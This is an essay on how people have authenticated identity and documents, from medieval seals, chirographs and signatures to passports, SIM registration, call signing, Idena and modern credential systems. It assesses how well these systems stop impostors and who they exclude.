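In eleventh-century England, people gave away land in front of witnesses by handing over an object that stood for the land, such as a twig or a piece of turf, and speaking a set form of words. The historian Jane Caplan (2014) explains in *Your Hand* that people relied on "hearing and seeing" the transfer, and that a written document was optional.

Monasteries kept some objects as evidence of gifts. When Earl Warenne made a gift to Lewes Priory in 1147, the bishop of Winchester cut hair from the heads of the earl and his brother, and the priory kept it, according to Stephen Mason's *The Signature in Law*. Durham Cathedral's archives hold a broken knife that symbolised a gift by Stephen de Bulmer. The historian Michael Clanchy notes in *Tenacious Letters* that the knife is larger than the parchment label recording the details. The hair and the knife helped people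 remember a gift by someone the witnesses already knew, but they could not identify a stranger.

Christians confirmed documents with a cross. On a grant made between 1068 and 1076, the scribe wrote the names of William the Conqueror and Queen Matilda next to their crosses. Anyone could draw a cross, so the mark itself gave no protection against copying. Its force came from its religious meaning and from the people who witnessed it. Mason writes that at one time in England only Jews could lawfully use a personal signature, while Christians had to use a cross or a seal.

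### The bishops' word against the pope's seal

A seal is an impression made in wax or metal with an engraved stamp. Early in the twelfth century, people still argued over whether a sealed letter was better evidence than a trustworthy person's word. King Henry I and Anselm, the archbishop of Canterbury, were in dispute in 1101 (by Caplan's account) or 1102 (by Clanchy's). Anselm's side relied on letters bearing the pope's lead seal. The king's side preferred the word of three bishops who had brought a spoken message from the pope, and dismissed the letters as sheepskins blackened with ink and weighted with "a little lump of lead".

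Each side had an interest in the evidence it preferred, but the king's supporters took the conventional view. According to Clanchy, a traditionalist of the time trusted a man's own word most, if reliable witnesses had heard it, then a messenger carrying his master's ring or knife, and then writing. This made some sense, because people can question a bishop but not a letter. A finance office makes the same choice when it rings a supplier instead of trusting an email.

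People could also get by without a seal when the recipient knew them well. *An introduction to the signature*, the opening chapter of Mason's book, quotes the abbot Bernard of Clairvaux telling a correspondent that he doesn't have his seal handy but that the correspondent will recognise his style. Style is weaker evidence of who wrote something now that programs can imitate a person's writing.

### How seals reached the serfs

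Before the Norman Conquest of 1066, the king was the only person in England known to have a seal for authenticating documents. Barons had them in the twelfth century, and Henry II's chief minister, Richard de Luci, complained that it had not been the custom for "every petty knight to have a seal". By the reign of Edward I (1272–1307), a statute required even serfs to have a seal, according to Clanchy's book *From Memory to Written Record*. Mason writes that by 1300 serfs and villeins, who were unfree tenants, were using documents to transfer property. Clanchy estimates that scribes may have written eight million charters for smallholders and serfs in the thirteenth century.

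Security does little to explain why seals spread. Clanchy thinks it would have been more sensible to have notaries sign documents and copy them into registers, as in southern Europe. He thinks seals caught on because they were attractive objects, much like the knives and rings people already trusted. Seals were also easy to damage, and later ones weren't always distinctive. The University of Nottingham's *Authentication of legal and administrative documents* describes a deed Maude Brewes sealed with a coat of arms in 1388. The arms may not have been unique to her family, because people could by then buy ready-made "personal" seals.

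Pressure from government and the courts explains more. Clanchy's book describes record-making as "a product of distrust", by which he means the distrust that came with conquest. The exacting demands of Norman officials led churchmen, and eventually laymen, to keep their own records. From the thirteenth century, plaintiffs needed written evidence of an agreement for a common-law court to uphold it.

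Once most people had seals, not having one became a disadvantage. Caplan reports that owning a seal was routine in England by 1300, and that people distrusted unsealed documents. This is the pattern we would expect from the earlier example of the missing badge, although the change took more than two centuries.

Some of the people who lost most from the demand for written proof had valid claims. Edward I's attorneys challenged great landowners to show a charter for their privileges, although earlier kings had made many grants without one. One Earl Warenne is supposed to have answered by showing the judges an "ancient and rusty sword". The inquiry threatened nearly all the magnates, and in the 1290s the government suspended it and accepted claims to rights held "from time out of mind". The magnates were powerful enough to win this exception, but a villager with an unwritten claim was presumably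 in a weaker position.

The demand for documents also produced forgeries. Monks often forged charters for land their monastery already owned, and Clanchy writes that the abbot of Chertsey used this method successfully during Edward's inquiry. Because the requirement for a credential came before the forgery in these cases, it is harder to use the amount of forgery to measure how badly a society needs stricter proof.

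### Who paid when someone misused a seal

A seal on a document showed that somebody had used the owner's stamp, but not that it was the owner. English law dealt with this by making owners responsible for their seals. William Herbert Page's *Effect Of Seal At Early Common Law* quotes the rule from Glanvill, a twelfth-century treatise. A man who admitted that a seal was his had to honour the charter, even if he denied agreeing to it. He was bound even if his bailiff had used the seal without permission, because he should have chosen a better person to look after it. Page thinks the rule applied even to a lost or stolen seal.

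In extracts from the thirteenth-century treatise Bracton, published in the Ames Foundation's *The Old Personal Actions*, a man who has written that he owes money is bound to pay it, even if nobody ever lent him any.

According to Britton, a later treatise, someone who lost a seal could have the loss announced at churches and markets, and documents sealed after the day of the loss would not bind him. The announcement in effect revoked the seal, but a thief could still use it until the news spread.

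Because owners bore the loss when their seals were misused, people who received sealed documents didn't have to find out who had pressed the stamp into the wax. A seal could therefore be useful to recipients even when it was a poor credential. By contrast, Britain's current rules on bank transfers move most of the loss from the deceived customer to the banks.

### What people added to the seal

People seldom relied on a seal alone. A late thirteenth-century deed by Matilda de Nevill named nine witnesses. A charter for Sele Priory had a seal, two crosses and a list of witnesses, and the ceremony included laying a Gospel book on the altar. In a dispute, the parties could question any witnesses still alive. A deed might also state where it was made, which could expose a forgery if one of the parties had been elsewhere that day.

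The chirograph protected the two parties to an agreement against each other. A scribe wrote the agreement twice on one sheet of parchment, wrote a word such as "CHIROGRAPHUM" between the copies, and cut through the word along a wavy or zigzag line. Each party kept one half, sealed by the other party. In a dispute, they put the halves together to see whether the edges and letters matched. A forger who had seen neither half had to guess the shape of the cut.

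The parties to a chirograph could check it without involving an official or letting anyone else know. The same is true of the keys that a mother's and daughter's phones can exchange when they meet, and both methods have the same limit. Matching halves showed that two people held copies of the same agreement, but a stranger couldn't learn from them who either person was.

The Statute of Merchants of 1285 used officials instead. The text in Fordham University's *Statuta de Mercatoribus (Statutes of Merchants)* sets out the procedure:

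1. A merchant who wanted security for a debt brought the debtor before a mayor and a royal clerk.
2. The debtor acknowledged the debt and the date for payment.
3. A clerk recorded this on a double roll. The mayor kept one part and the clerks kept the other.
4. The clerk wrote out a bond in his own hand, which then received the debtor's seal and a royal seal.
5. The royal seal came in two pieces. The mayor kept the larger and the clerk kept the other, so neither could seal a bond alone.

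Mason explains that the clerk's handwriting helped prove the bond genuine because the people who relied on it knew his hand. The earlier statute of 1283 can be read two ways. In the version Fordham University publishes, the clerk's hand "shall be known", while in the Ames Foundation's translation the clerk enrols the debt "so that it may be known". Under the 1285 procedure, a forger still had to produce a bond that matched the rolls.

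These are strong protections against forgery, but the statute's stated reason for them is debt collection. Merchants had no quick way to recover their debts, and many were staying away from England. Under the new procedure, a mayor could jail most debtors as soon as the payment date had passed, without a further trial of the debt. Careful enrolment made this harsh remedy easier to defend.

The clerk's fee was a penny in the pound, or about 0.4%. Registration was voluntary, but creditors who weren't merchants began requiring it of ordinary debtors, even for debts of halfpennies and farthings. A borrower who refused might get no loan. After complaints, an ordinance of 1311 restricted the system to dealings between merchants and required four known men as witnesses. Parliament revoked that ordinance in 1322, along with the rest of its series. Both statutes excluded Jews from the system.

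### Why people began to sign

Signatures replaced seals slowly. Caplan dates the acceptance of signatures in England to the late fourteenth and early fifteenth centuries. The earliest known signed deed in the University of Nottingham's collections is from 1466, and people did not usually sign deeds until the sixteenth century. Even then, seals and signatures were used together for a long time.

| Possible cause | When it was present | How well it explains the change in England |
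|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Widespread by the twelfth century | Poorly for the first signatures, better for later law |
| Familiarity with writing | Common even among serfs by about 1300 | Necessary, but people could use documents without signing them |
| Stable surnames | Gaining ground by the mid-fourteenth century | Well, because the timing fits |
| Paper | Overtook parchment in the later Middle Ages | Plausibly, as documents became everyday objects |
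| Notaries' registers | Southern Europe from the twelfth century | Well for why southern Europe signed earlier |

Forgery is a weak explanation for the first signatures because it was common long before them. In 1238 an archdeacon complained to the pope that people at Canterbury committed every kind of forgery, yet English deeds remained unsigned for at least two more centuries. Historians may underestimate how common forgery was, since the best forgeries can still pass as genuine. But unless forgery increased sharply around 1400, it can't explain why signing began then.

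In southern Europe, the revival of Roman law in the twelfth century gave notaries the job of identifying the parties and signing documents. A notary's signature often had an elaborate flourish, and an official register held a specimen so that anyone could check later signatures against it. England rarely needed notaries, because people could authenticate documents with their own seals. Forgers worked in both regions, so institutions explain this difference better than forgery does.

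Literacy matters too, but Caplan puts more weight on growing confidence in written documents and the spread of hereditary surnames than on more people being able to write their names. A signature identifies someone more easily if they keep the same name for life. Clanchy argues that literacy among ordinary people grew out of bureaucracy, so record-keeping probably helped create the conditions for signing.

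A better argument that forgery drove the change is that signatures replaced seals as seals became less distinctive. Ready-made seals were on sale by the later Middle Ages, at about the time people began to sign. In the 1750s the judge Lord Hardwicke refused to treat a seal on a will as a signature, giving as a reason that "common seals are all alike". But he ruled more than three centuries after signatures had gained acceptance, and as late as 1681 a court had suggested that sealing a will was as good as signing it.

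Fraud had a clearer influence on legislation. The Statute of Frauds of 1677 required signed documents for certain important transactions, including some involving land and wills. Caplan links it to the many fraudulent claims that seem to have followed the English Civil War. Signing was already a widespread habit, and fraud helped make it a legal requirement.

Forgery also created work for experts. After a secretary forged the signature of Charles IX of France, a royal charter of 1570 established a professional body of handwriting examiners. In England, early eighteenth-century courts usually asked people who knew a writer's handwriting whether it was genuine. People kept using signatures as trade expanded among strangers later in the century, but specialists took over the job of checking them.

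### When any mark would do

English judges have accepted many kinds of signatures. Caplan lists rubber stamps, initials, false names, and a mark made by an illiterate person holding a pen that someone else guided. In one case the words "your loving mother" were enough, because the document also named her. Judges asked whether the person had intended the mark as a signature, and relied on witnesses and other circumstances to settle other questions.

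Germany's supreme commercial court took a stricter view in 1877, ruling that a signature without a single recognisable letter was invalid unless a notary had certified it. The cases are not quite alike, because the German court was judging a commercial note, while most of the English decisions concerned wills. Rejecting a badly made signature on a will could defeat the wishes of someone who had since died, and a will normally had witnesses.

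The English approach let people sign even if illness or a lack of schooling prevented them from writing. The German one gave those who received a note more certainty, but someone with poor handwriting had to find a notary. Legibility was also an odd test of authenticity, because a forger can copy a legible name. In a 1997 case about Elvis Presley's signature, an English judge remarked that most signatures are distinctive because they are "frequently highly distorted".

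### How courts came to accept photographs

When photographs reached the courts in the nineteenth century, people already knew that they could mislead. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) quotes a joke from 1861 about a lady whose portrait looked ten years younger after the finishing artist had worked on it. In the same decade, William Mumler sold portraits in which dead relatives seemed to float above the sitter. Experienced photographers watched him work and couldn't find the trick.

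Some judges still put great trust in photographs. In 1882 Georgia's supreme court could not imagine a "more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". But a more cautious approach prevailed. A year earlier, New York's highest court had decided that a photograph was like a painted portrait, so a witness had to swear that it was a good likeness, and the other side could dispute this. In theory the jury relied on the witness, and the picture only illustrated the testimony.

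Courts later began to admit pictures of events that no available witness had seen. In a 1976 American case, a bank camera began filming only after the robbers had locked the staff in the vault. Other witnesses explained how the film was loaded, who handled it afterwards and how it was developed. Portable tape recorders became available in the 1950s, and courts applied similar principles to sound recordings.

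Diamantis and colleagues conclude that courts can cope even with undetectable fakes, because lawyers can investigate where evidence came from and compare it with other facts. Their history shows that courts kept using photographs, but not how often faked ones misled juries. They concede that jurors are unlikely to treat a picture as a mere illustration, and that possible manipulation often goes unexamined. Habgood-Coote also appeals to the history of photography without showing how often fakes misled people.

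Societies have also removed restrictions on who may speak. Courts once refused testimony from groups they assumed were likely to lie, including criminal defendants, both parties to a civil dispute, their spouses and atheists. From the 1840s, legislatures in Britain and the United States abolished these bars one after another and left juries to judge the witnesses, though juries had no reliable way to spot a liar. In the research that Diamantis and colleagues cite, people tell truth from lies only about 54% of the time.

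Courts replaced the gate with cross-examination, so unreliable speech doesn't always lead to stricter gates. But cross-examination is slow and expensive. A trial can take months, and a judge can compel witnesses to attend and punish them for lying. A mother on the phone with a supposed lawyer has only a few minutes and can't make him answer.

### The passport after the First World War

Before 1914, people could travel through most of western Europe without a passport. Governments introduced strict passport controls during the First World War to catch spies, stop men from avoiding military service and keep track of enemy nationals. Impersonation influenced the design of passports more than the decision to require them. In August 1914 the German spy Carl Hans Lody entered Britain on a genuine American passport belonging to Charles Inglis. The passport had no photograph, which made it much easier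 for someone else to use. The United States began requiring photographs later that year, and Britain followed in 1915.

The controls continued after the war. In 1920 delegates at an international conference in Paris hoped for an eventual return to pre-war freedom of travel, but considered it too soon and recommended a standard passport booklet. Another conference in Geneva in 1926 also left the system in place. By then governments were using passports and visas to limit immigration and protect jobs, so they still had a reason to keep them in peacetime.

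Some rules did relax. In 1921 the United States stopped requiring its own citizens to carry passports in peacetime, although it kept controls on foreigners. In 1995 a group of European countries ended routine passport checks at the borders between them. That change took eighty years and an agreement among governments, and travellers from outside the group still needed passports to enter.

The system was hardest on people with no state to vouch for them. In 1921 the Soviet government took citizenship away from many Russians who had fled abroad. The League of Nations responded the next year with a travel document for refugees, the Nansen passport, but it didn't give holders a general right to enter other countries.

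### What cheap copying changes

Seals took more than two centuries to spread from the king to the serfs, and signatures took about as long again to become usual on deeds. People had time to invent chirographs and registers, and to learn which documents to trust. Voice cloning became cheap within a few years, so families and companies have to change their habits much faster. New defences can also spread faster. An issuer can now tell verifiers about a stolen credential within a day, instead of waiting for the next market day.

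An error rate that was tolerable for seals could be disastrous for voices, partly because forgers can now make many more attempts. If one forgery in a thousand succeeds, a forger who makes one a week would succeed about once every 19 years, while software that makes a thousand calls a day would succeed about once a day. Medieval forgers were also likely to be claiming a particular piece of land, and neighbours could object. A fraudster with a cloned voice can ring someone in another country and disappear after the payment.

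Seals and signatures are also poor guides to the effects of modern identity systems because no issuer could withdraw them or follow their use from one transaction to the next. People could buy a seal or write their own name. The modern equivalents are family passphrases and keys that two people exchange. An identity wallet is much closer to a passport, because its owner depends on a state to grant the main credential and keep it valid. The long, mostly tolerant history of the signature is therefore little reassurance about wallets.

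The role of courts and governments in spreading seals and passports is more relevant today. People adopted seals without strong evidence that they stopped forgers, and wartime governments imposed passport controls mainly for reasons other than impersonation. If the same holds now, the proof that officials, banks and employers require will be a better guide to the spread of credentials than the number of cloned voices. Edward I's retreat over unwritten rights also shows that those who demand a credential can accept other evidence from people who never had a chance to get one.

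## Do identity requirements stop impostors?

Governments and companies usually justify identity requirements by promising that they will reduce fraud. Hong Kong's SIM card register, the digital signatures on American phone calls and a personhood experiment called Idena have all run long enough for their results to be compared with that promise. South Korea's real-name rule lasted five years, but it targeted abuse rather than impersonation.

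### Hong Kong's SIM card register

People in Hong Kong could once buy a prepaid SIM card without giving a name. In March 2022, the government began requiring people to register new prepaid cards under their real names, and it gave owners of existing cards until February 2023 to do the same. Since February 24, 2023, no SIM card issued and used in Hong Kong works until its owner has registered it. The government said this would close a loophole for criminals and help the police investigate crimes such as phone scams.

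Phone scams then more than tripled, from 2,831 cases in 2022 to 9,204 in 2024, according to the Hong Kong government's *Stepping up efforts to combat fraud*. Adding police figures from The Star's *Phone scams drop in Hong Kong but too early to tell* (2023) gives a monthly average for each stage of the rule:

| Period | Stage of the rule | Phone scam cases per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Registration not yet open | 95 |
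| 2022 | Compulsory for new cards from March | 236 |
| January–March 2023 | Compulsory for all cards from February 24 | 199 |
| April–December 2023 | Compulsory | 291 |
| 2024 | Compulsory, stricter checks from October | 767 |
| January–August 2025 | Compulsory, with the stricter checks | 615 |

The first jump came before the rule covered existing cards. Deception cases of all kinds rose by 45% in 2022, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong disconnects phones without real-name registered SIMs as deadline arrives* (2023), though phone scams rose much faster. In early 2023, there were about half as many cases as in the previous quarter. The police said it was too early to credit registration with the fall. Officials later did credit it, as South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong authorities deactivate more than 1 million SIM cards* reported, but the fall didn't last.

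There might have been even more scams without the rule. If registration halved the number, Hong Kong would have had about 18,400 scams in 2024 without it, six and a half times as many as in 2022. A benefit that large is possible but unlikely.

The United States is a rough comparison, because its rules require phone companies to know their customers but don't specify what identification to collect. The US telecoms regulator's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (FCC, 2025) records a 27% fall in complaints about faked caller numbers between 2022 and 2024, while phone scams in Hong Kong tripled. But complaints about faked numbers and police reports of scams measure different things, and the two places differ in many other ways. A fair test would compare similar places that introduced registration at different times.

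The register will also probably stop few scams because the person who answers the phone never sees it. Registration can deter scammers only if they expect the police to trace them through the card. An interviewee in Hong Kong Free Press' *Spam or scam* (2024) said the scheme was meant to help fight scams after the fact and "can't prevent scams".

Tracing also fails if the card is in someone else's name. By the end of August 2025, phone companies in Hong Kong, a city of about 7.5 million people, had refused to register about 5.2 million prepaid SIM cards and cancelled the registrations of another 3.67 million. One person could register ten cards with each company, a limit the government wants to cut to three. South China Morning Post's *4 arrested in Hong Kong crackdown on SIM card scheme* describes a group suspected of acquiring cards in bulk to open social media accounts for scammers. Foreign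 SIM cards are exempt from registration, but more than 70% of scam calls in the first eight months of 2025 came from within Hong Kong. When a legislator asked how many of the scammers' cards were registered to residents, the government gave no figure.

Stricter enrolment may have helped more than the original rule. In October 2024 phone companies had to make the government's identity app, iAM Smart, the default way for residents to register, and monthly phone scams in 2025 were 20% below the 2024 average. Total deception cases still rose by 4.3% in the first half of 2025, so some fraudsters may have switched from phone scams to other kinds of fraud. Publicity campaigns and the removal of fraudulent posts could also explain part of the fall in phone scams.

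### What a signature on an American call attests

The United States instead tried to make caller ID trustworthy. A 2019 law required phone companies to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN, and by May 2026 they had been deploying it for about five years, according to the *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026).

The caller's phone company attaches a signed record to the call. The record contains the company's name, the number that will appear on the recipient's screen and a grade. The recipient's phone company uses a public key to check that the record is genuine. The caller holds no credential and may not know the system exists. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains the grades. The last column adds figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which cover calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use the firm's software.

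| Grade | Does the phone company know its customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to the number? | Share of these calls that are robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1.6% |
| B | Yes | No | 3.8% |
| C | No, or it can't meet the other criteria | No | 7.8% |

Even an A-level attestation means only that the caller is entitled to use that number. The FCC's *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025) acknowledges that the system doesn't tell people who is calling. An impostor using his own number could get an A and still tell a parent that he is their daughter's attorney.

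In August 2026, only 54.8% of calls reaching TransNexus' customers were signed, and 33.8% had an A, up from 25.2% ten months earlier according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025). Older networks can't carry the signatures. TNS (2025), which also sells call-screening services, found that 84% of traffic between the largest companies was signed. Because so many honest calls are still unsigned, a missing signature is weak evidence against a caller, and phone companies can't simply block every unsigned call.

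Robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls, and a call with an A attestation was half as likely as the average call to be one. Other calls were therefore about twice as likely as robocalls to carry an A, which is a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of the caller. The ratio for listeners judging a cloned voice was only 1.2, while a clerk deciding whether to change a supplier's bank details needed about 10. The comparison is loose, because many robocalls don't impersonate anyone and many impostors dial by hand.

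### When the wrong calls get an A

The grades are only as reliable as the phone companies' checks. In January 2024 Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that carried a clone of President Biden's voice and displayed the number of a New Hampshire political operative who had nothing to do with them. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers it used. Lingo's signature made the false number look more trustworthy.

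Banks have the same problem. The American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or B attestation. This somewhat exaggerates the failure, because a B doesn't mean that the caller's right to use the number was confirmed. The FCC doesn't report how many calls had an A.

Numeracle, a company that verifies callers, told the FCC in October 2025 that 48% of illegal calls had an A grade. If that is a share of all illegal calls, an A was nearly twice as common among illegal calls as among calls in general, and should have made people more suspicious. If it is a share of signed illegal calls only, the right comparison is with all signed calls, about 69% of which had an A, and the grade would have been mildly reassuring. Estimates of how useful signatures are therefore depend heavily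 on who makes them and which calls they include.

The phone company that grades a call is also paid by the caller, or by another company that brought in the caller. The FCC is concerned that some companies may sell better grades and has proposed banning this. It blames wrong grades mainly on vague criteria in one paragraph and mainly on dishonest companies in the next. Clearer rules would help with vague criteria, but dishonest companies have to lose the right to sign calls. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system, reports that FCC enforcement and other orders led it to remove many companies in 2025 and add many others.

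### Fewer faked numbers, but not fewer unwanted calls

Complaints to the FCC give some idea of what changed for the public:

| Subject of complaint | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked caller numbers | 57,075 | 31,594 | 29,180 | −49% |
| Recorded or automated calls, and junk faxes | 46,189 | 31,042 | 33,137 | −28% |
| Sales calls to people on the Do Not Call list | 97,677 | 57,917 | 73,028 | −25% |

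Part of the fall in the first row may have happened because people gave up on complaining, which would probably affect every row. If complaints about faked numbers had fallen only as much as the others, there would have been about 42,000 in 2024. The actual number was about 30% lower. Call signing can explain some of that difference, along with fines and call blocking. This estimate is rough because one complaint can count in several rows, and signing may have reduced the other kinds of calls too.

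In 2024 complaints about faked numbers fell by another 8%, but complaints about sales calls rose by 26%. This would happen if callers switched from faked numbers to real ones. The FCC (2025) says robocallers have gotten around its protections by using the growing number of internet phone companies that have access to phone numbers.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which runs the Do Not Call list, keeps its own count of complaints. It received 2.6 million in the 2025 fiscal year, more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Robocall complaints were still well below their 2017 peak, but the Commission attributes this to law enforcement, including action against internet phone companies and lawsuits against suppliers of dialling software. The peak came about four years before phone companies began signing calls, so signing can't explain the whole decline.

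### Renting a real person

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, shows what can happen when a credential is very hard to fake. It aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal share of rewards. In *Compressed to 0*, Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman studied its accounts up to May 2022.

Every one to three weeks, all Idena participants had the same two minutes to solve six picture puzzles. Few people could solve enough for two accounts at once, and programs did not pass in that period. Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw that money, which cancelled the account, so a buyer had to worry that the seller had kept a copy of the key.

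These defences mostly worked, but operators found they didn't need to fake or buy an account. They got real people to keep solving the puzzles and hand over their keys, sometimes for payment. The system had counted people correctly, but many of them did not control their own accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities, fewer than 0.6% of those on the network, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and almost half the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts.

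Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little financial reason to exaggerate the failure, though by then Idena had switched to a different design. The rewards encouraged the practice. A participant could earn as little as $2 to $14 for half an hour's work every few weeks, but an operator with many accounts could collect that amount on each one. A credential that only lets someone post on a forum earns its holder nothing, but a fraudster could pay to use it. Credentials keep impostors out only if obtaining one costs them more than being accepted is worth. Once people rent out credentials, that cost depends on the lowest price any holder will accept, however difficult the enrolment test is.

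Frequent checks don't stop people from letting others use their credentials, because the real holder can still show up and pass each check. Idena, for example, required participants to prove they were human at least every three weeks. Limits on use are more promising because, as Porcelli notes, one person could otherwise vouch for any number of programs.

People should charge more to lend out an account tied to their legal identity, since they risk prosecution. Arrests in Hong Kong suggest that many take the risk anyway. In the first eight months of 2025, police there arrested 4,906 people for fraud and money laundering, and about 70% of them were "stooge" account holders, who let criminals use their accounts. Since late 2023, courts have lengthened the sentences of 169 such people, to between 21 and 75 months. The names on the accounts did help police make arrests, but mostly of account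 holders rather than the criminals who used their accounts.

### Where the fraud goes

When a credential becomes hard to fake, fraudsters have more reason to get a genuine one. They can try to deceive the issuer at enrolment, as in the Lingo case, where the phone company took its customer's word. They can also target recovery, the process for replacing a lost credential. Recovery is hard to secure because it has to work for people who have lost their usual proof of identity. If the issuer verifies them by phone or video call, it is again relying on a voice or face.

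A fraudster can also pressure a credential's owner instead of stealing the credential. Sharon Brightwell would have passed any identity check at her bank, because she was the customer and was withdrawing her own money. A check on the caller might have helped her, but only if she had asked for it and known what answer to expect.

People are likely to believe a stolen credential more readily than a cloned voice, because they think of credentials as the remedy for cloning. In the example of the daughter's call, the invented starting odds were 1 to 4 that the caller was genuine. If 95% of genuine callers and 1% of impostors can present a credential, a caller who presents one is 96% likely to be genuine. If theft and rental raise the share of impostors who can present one to 10%, that probability falls to 70%, but the recipient sees the same credential and may still act as if it were 96%.

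Losses can then grow even as fraud becomes rarer. Suppose a company lets staff pay up to $1,000 on the basis of a phone call and loses that amount to fraud ten times a year, for a total of $10,000. It introduces credentials, which stop nine of the ten frauds, and raises the limit to $20,000 for verified callers. A single fraud with a stolen credential can now cost $20,000, twice the previous yearly total. Something similar happened to the company that trusted false invoices because they came from its supplier's real mailbox. Companies can prevent this by continuing to call back to confirm large payments, even when the caller has a valid credential.

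### If the cryptography weakens

Each stolen or rented credential lets in a limited number of impostors. A flaw in the algorithm behind an issuer's signature could be much worse, because anyone who exploited it could forge as many credentials as they liked. Every verifier would accept them, and the issuer couldn't revoke them because it wouldn't know they existed.

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on December 5, 2026 made this risk less theoretical. The weaknesses their researchers found have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The two companies found them separately and point out that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, so others may find them too. Both companies now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

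They did not say whether the weaknesses affect digital signatures, encryption or both, how much computing power an attack would need, or exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether identity wallets or signed calls are at risk. Three days earlier, US agencies had said the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption.

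The companies recommend moving to NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers and are unaffected by these weaknesses. But those standards may not last either. In separate research that week, Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It found no practical way to break either, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack affected no system in use.

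Since nobody can be sure which algorithms will last, credential systems need to be able to replace them. For an identity wallet, this would take several steps:

1. Verifiers update their software to accept both old and new signatures.
2. Wallet makers update their apps and, where necessary, holders replace their phones.
3. Issuers grant every holder a new credential signed with the new algorithm.
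4. Verifiers stop accepting the old signatures.

A forger can keep using the old algorithm until verifiers stop accepting it, so a half-finished change gives little protection. If verifiers stop too soon, they turn away honest people who don't have a new credential yet. Call signing should be easier to change, because phone companies, not their customers, hold the certificates and already have to renew them regularly. Anonymous credentials may be harder to change, because they need special signatures or proofs, while NIST's post-quantum signature standards cover ordinary signing.

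### Which impostors credentials keep out

Credentials work best against impostors who have to fake the thing the credential certifies. American complaints about faked numbers fell by about half in three years. That left them about 30% lower than if they had fallen only as fast as complaints about other unwanted calls. Idena kept out almost all programs while its puzzles were still too hard for them. The evidence shows no comparable success against callers who have a working phone line and tell a false story, since phone scams increased after Hong Kong introduced its register.

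None of these systems tested showing the recipient a verified name, the kind of credential that would help most against a cloned voice, so the size of that benefit is unknown. It would probably be largest for calls from banks and other organisations whose names people recognise, and small when a stranger gives a real name the recipient doesn't know. Verified names would also do little against a fraudster who needs only one success and has the means to steal or rent a credential.

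The FCC's call-branding proposal of October 2025 could provide a better test. Phone companies that tell a customer a call has an A would also have to display the caller's verified name. If the rule takes effect, researchers could compare losses to fake bank calls among customers who see the names and similar customers who don't. They should also count losses through other channels, in case fraudsters switch to text messages.

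## Who is left out when communication needs a credential

The Hong Kong phone companies that refused to register some SIM cards presumably turned away some fraudsters, but may also have excluded honest people whose papers didn't match. To use a credential, a person normally needs a legal identity and a suitable phone, must enrol and pass a face or fingerprint check, and must be able to recover the credential after losing it. Receivers who treat a missing credential as suspicious can't tell an honest person who couldn't meet one of these requirements from an impostor.

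### People without papers

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, down from just over a billion in 2017, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. More than half are children whose births were never registered, so the total overstates how many adults a credential requirement would shut out today. But a child without a birth certificate may grow up unable to get an ID. The shortage is worst in Sub-Saharan Africa, where about 80% of adults have an ID, and fewer than 70% do in nine countries.

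Many of these people already need a credential to get a phone. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) counts 155 countries that require an ID to register a SIM card. In the World Bank's survey, about 41% of adults without an ID said they could not buy a SIM card. Some of the rest may live where no such rule applies, while others may use a card registered to a relative. Using relatives' cards makes a SIM register less useful to the police, because the person using a card in someone else's name may be a fraudster or just someone without an ID.

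Women's World Banking, a nonprofit, also looked at why women lack an ID in countries where men are much more likely to have one. The most common reasons were the distance to a registration centre (47%) and missing documents (42%), and 35% mentioned the fee. A trip to town can cost a rural worker a day's wages. Some women can't get an ID without a birth certificate, or a birth certificate without an ID.

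A paper ID is often not enough to prove identity online. According to *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026), more than 2.8 billion people, including 1.8 billion adults, lack access to an online digital ID. In the surveyed countries that offer one, only about 32% of adults told the World Bank that they had it. Many of the others may have no use for it yet, but they would be excluded if phone companies or platforms began to require it.

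The gap between men and women is narrowing for ordinary IDs but reappearing for digital ones. Eichholtzer reports that men lead by 11 percentage points in Turkey and 9 in Ukraine, although women lead by 8 in Mongolia and 4 in Thailand.

### People without a suitable phone

The United Nations agency for digital technologies estimates that 84% of people aged ten and over own some kind of mobile phone (ITU, 2026). The share exceeds 95% in high-income countries but is 57% in low-income ones. Most identity wallets need a smartphone, which fewer people have. The American figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026), and the figures for poorer countries come from TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, which describes a survey by the mobile industry's trade body.

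| Group | Share who own a smartphone |
|---|---|
| American adults | 91% |
| Americans aged 65 and over | 79% |
| Americans with household incomes under $30,000 | 80% |
| Americans with household incomes of $100,000 or more | 98% |
| Men in low- and middle-income countries | 73% |
| Women in low- and middle-income countries | 64% |

Even fewer people could use a wallet, because some services also require device attestation, an assurance from the manufacturer or platform that the phone and its software are approved.

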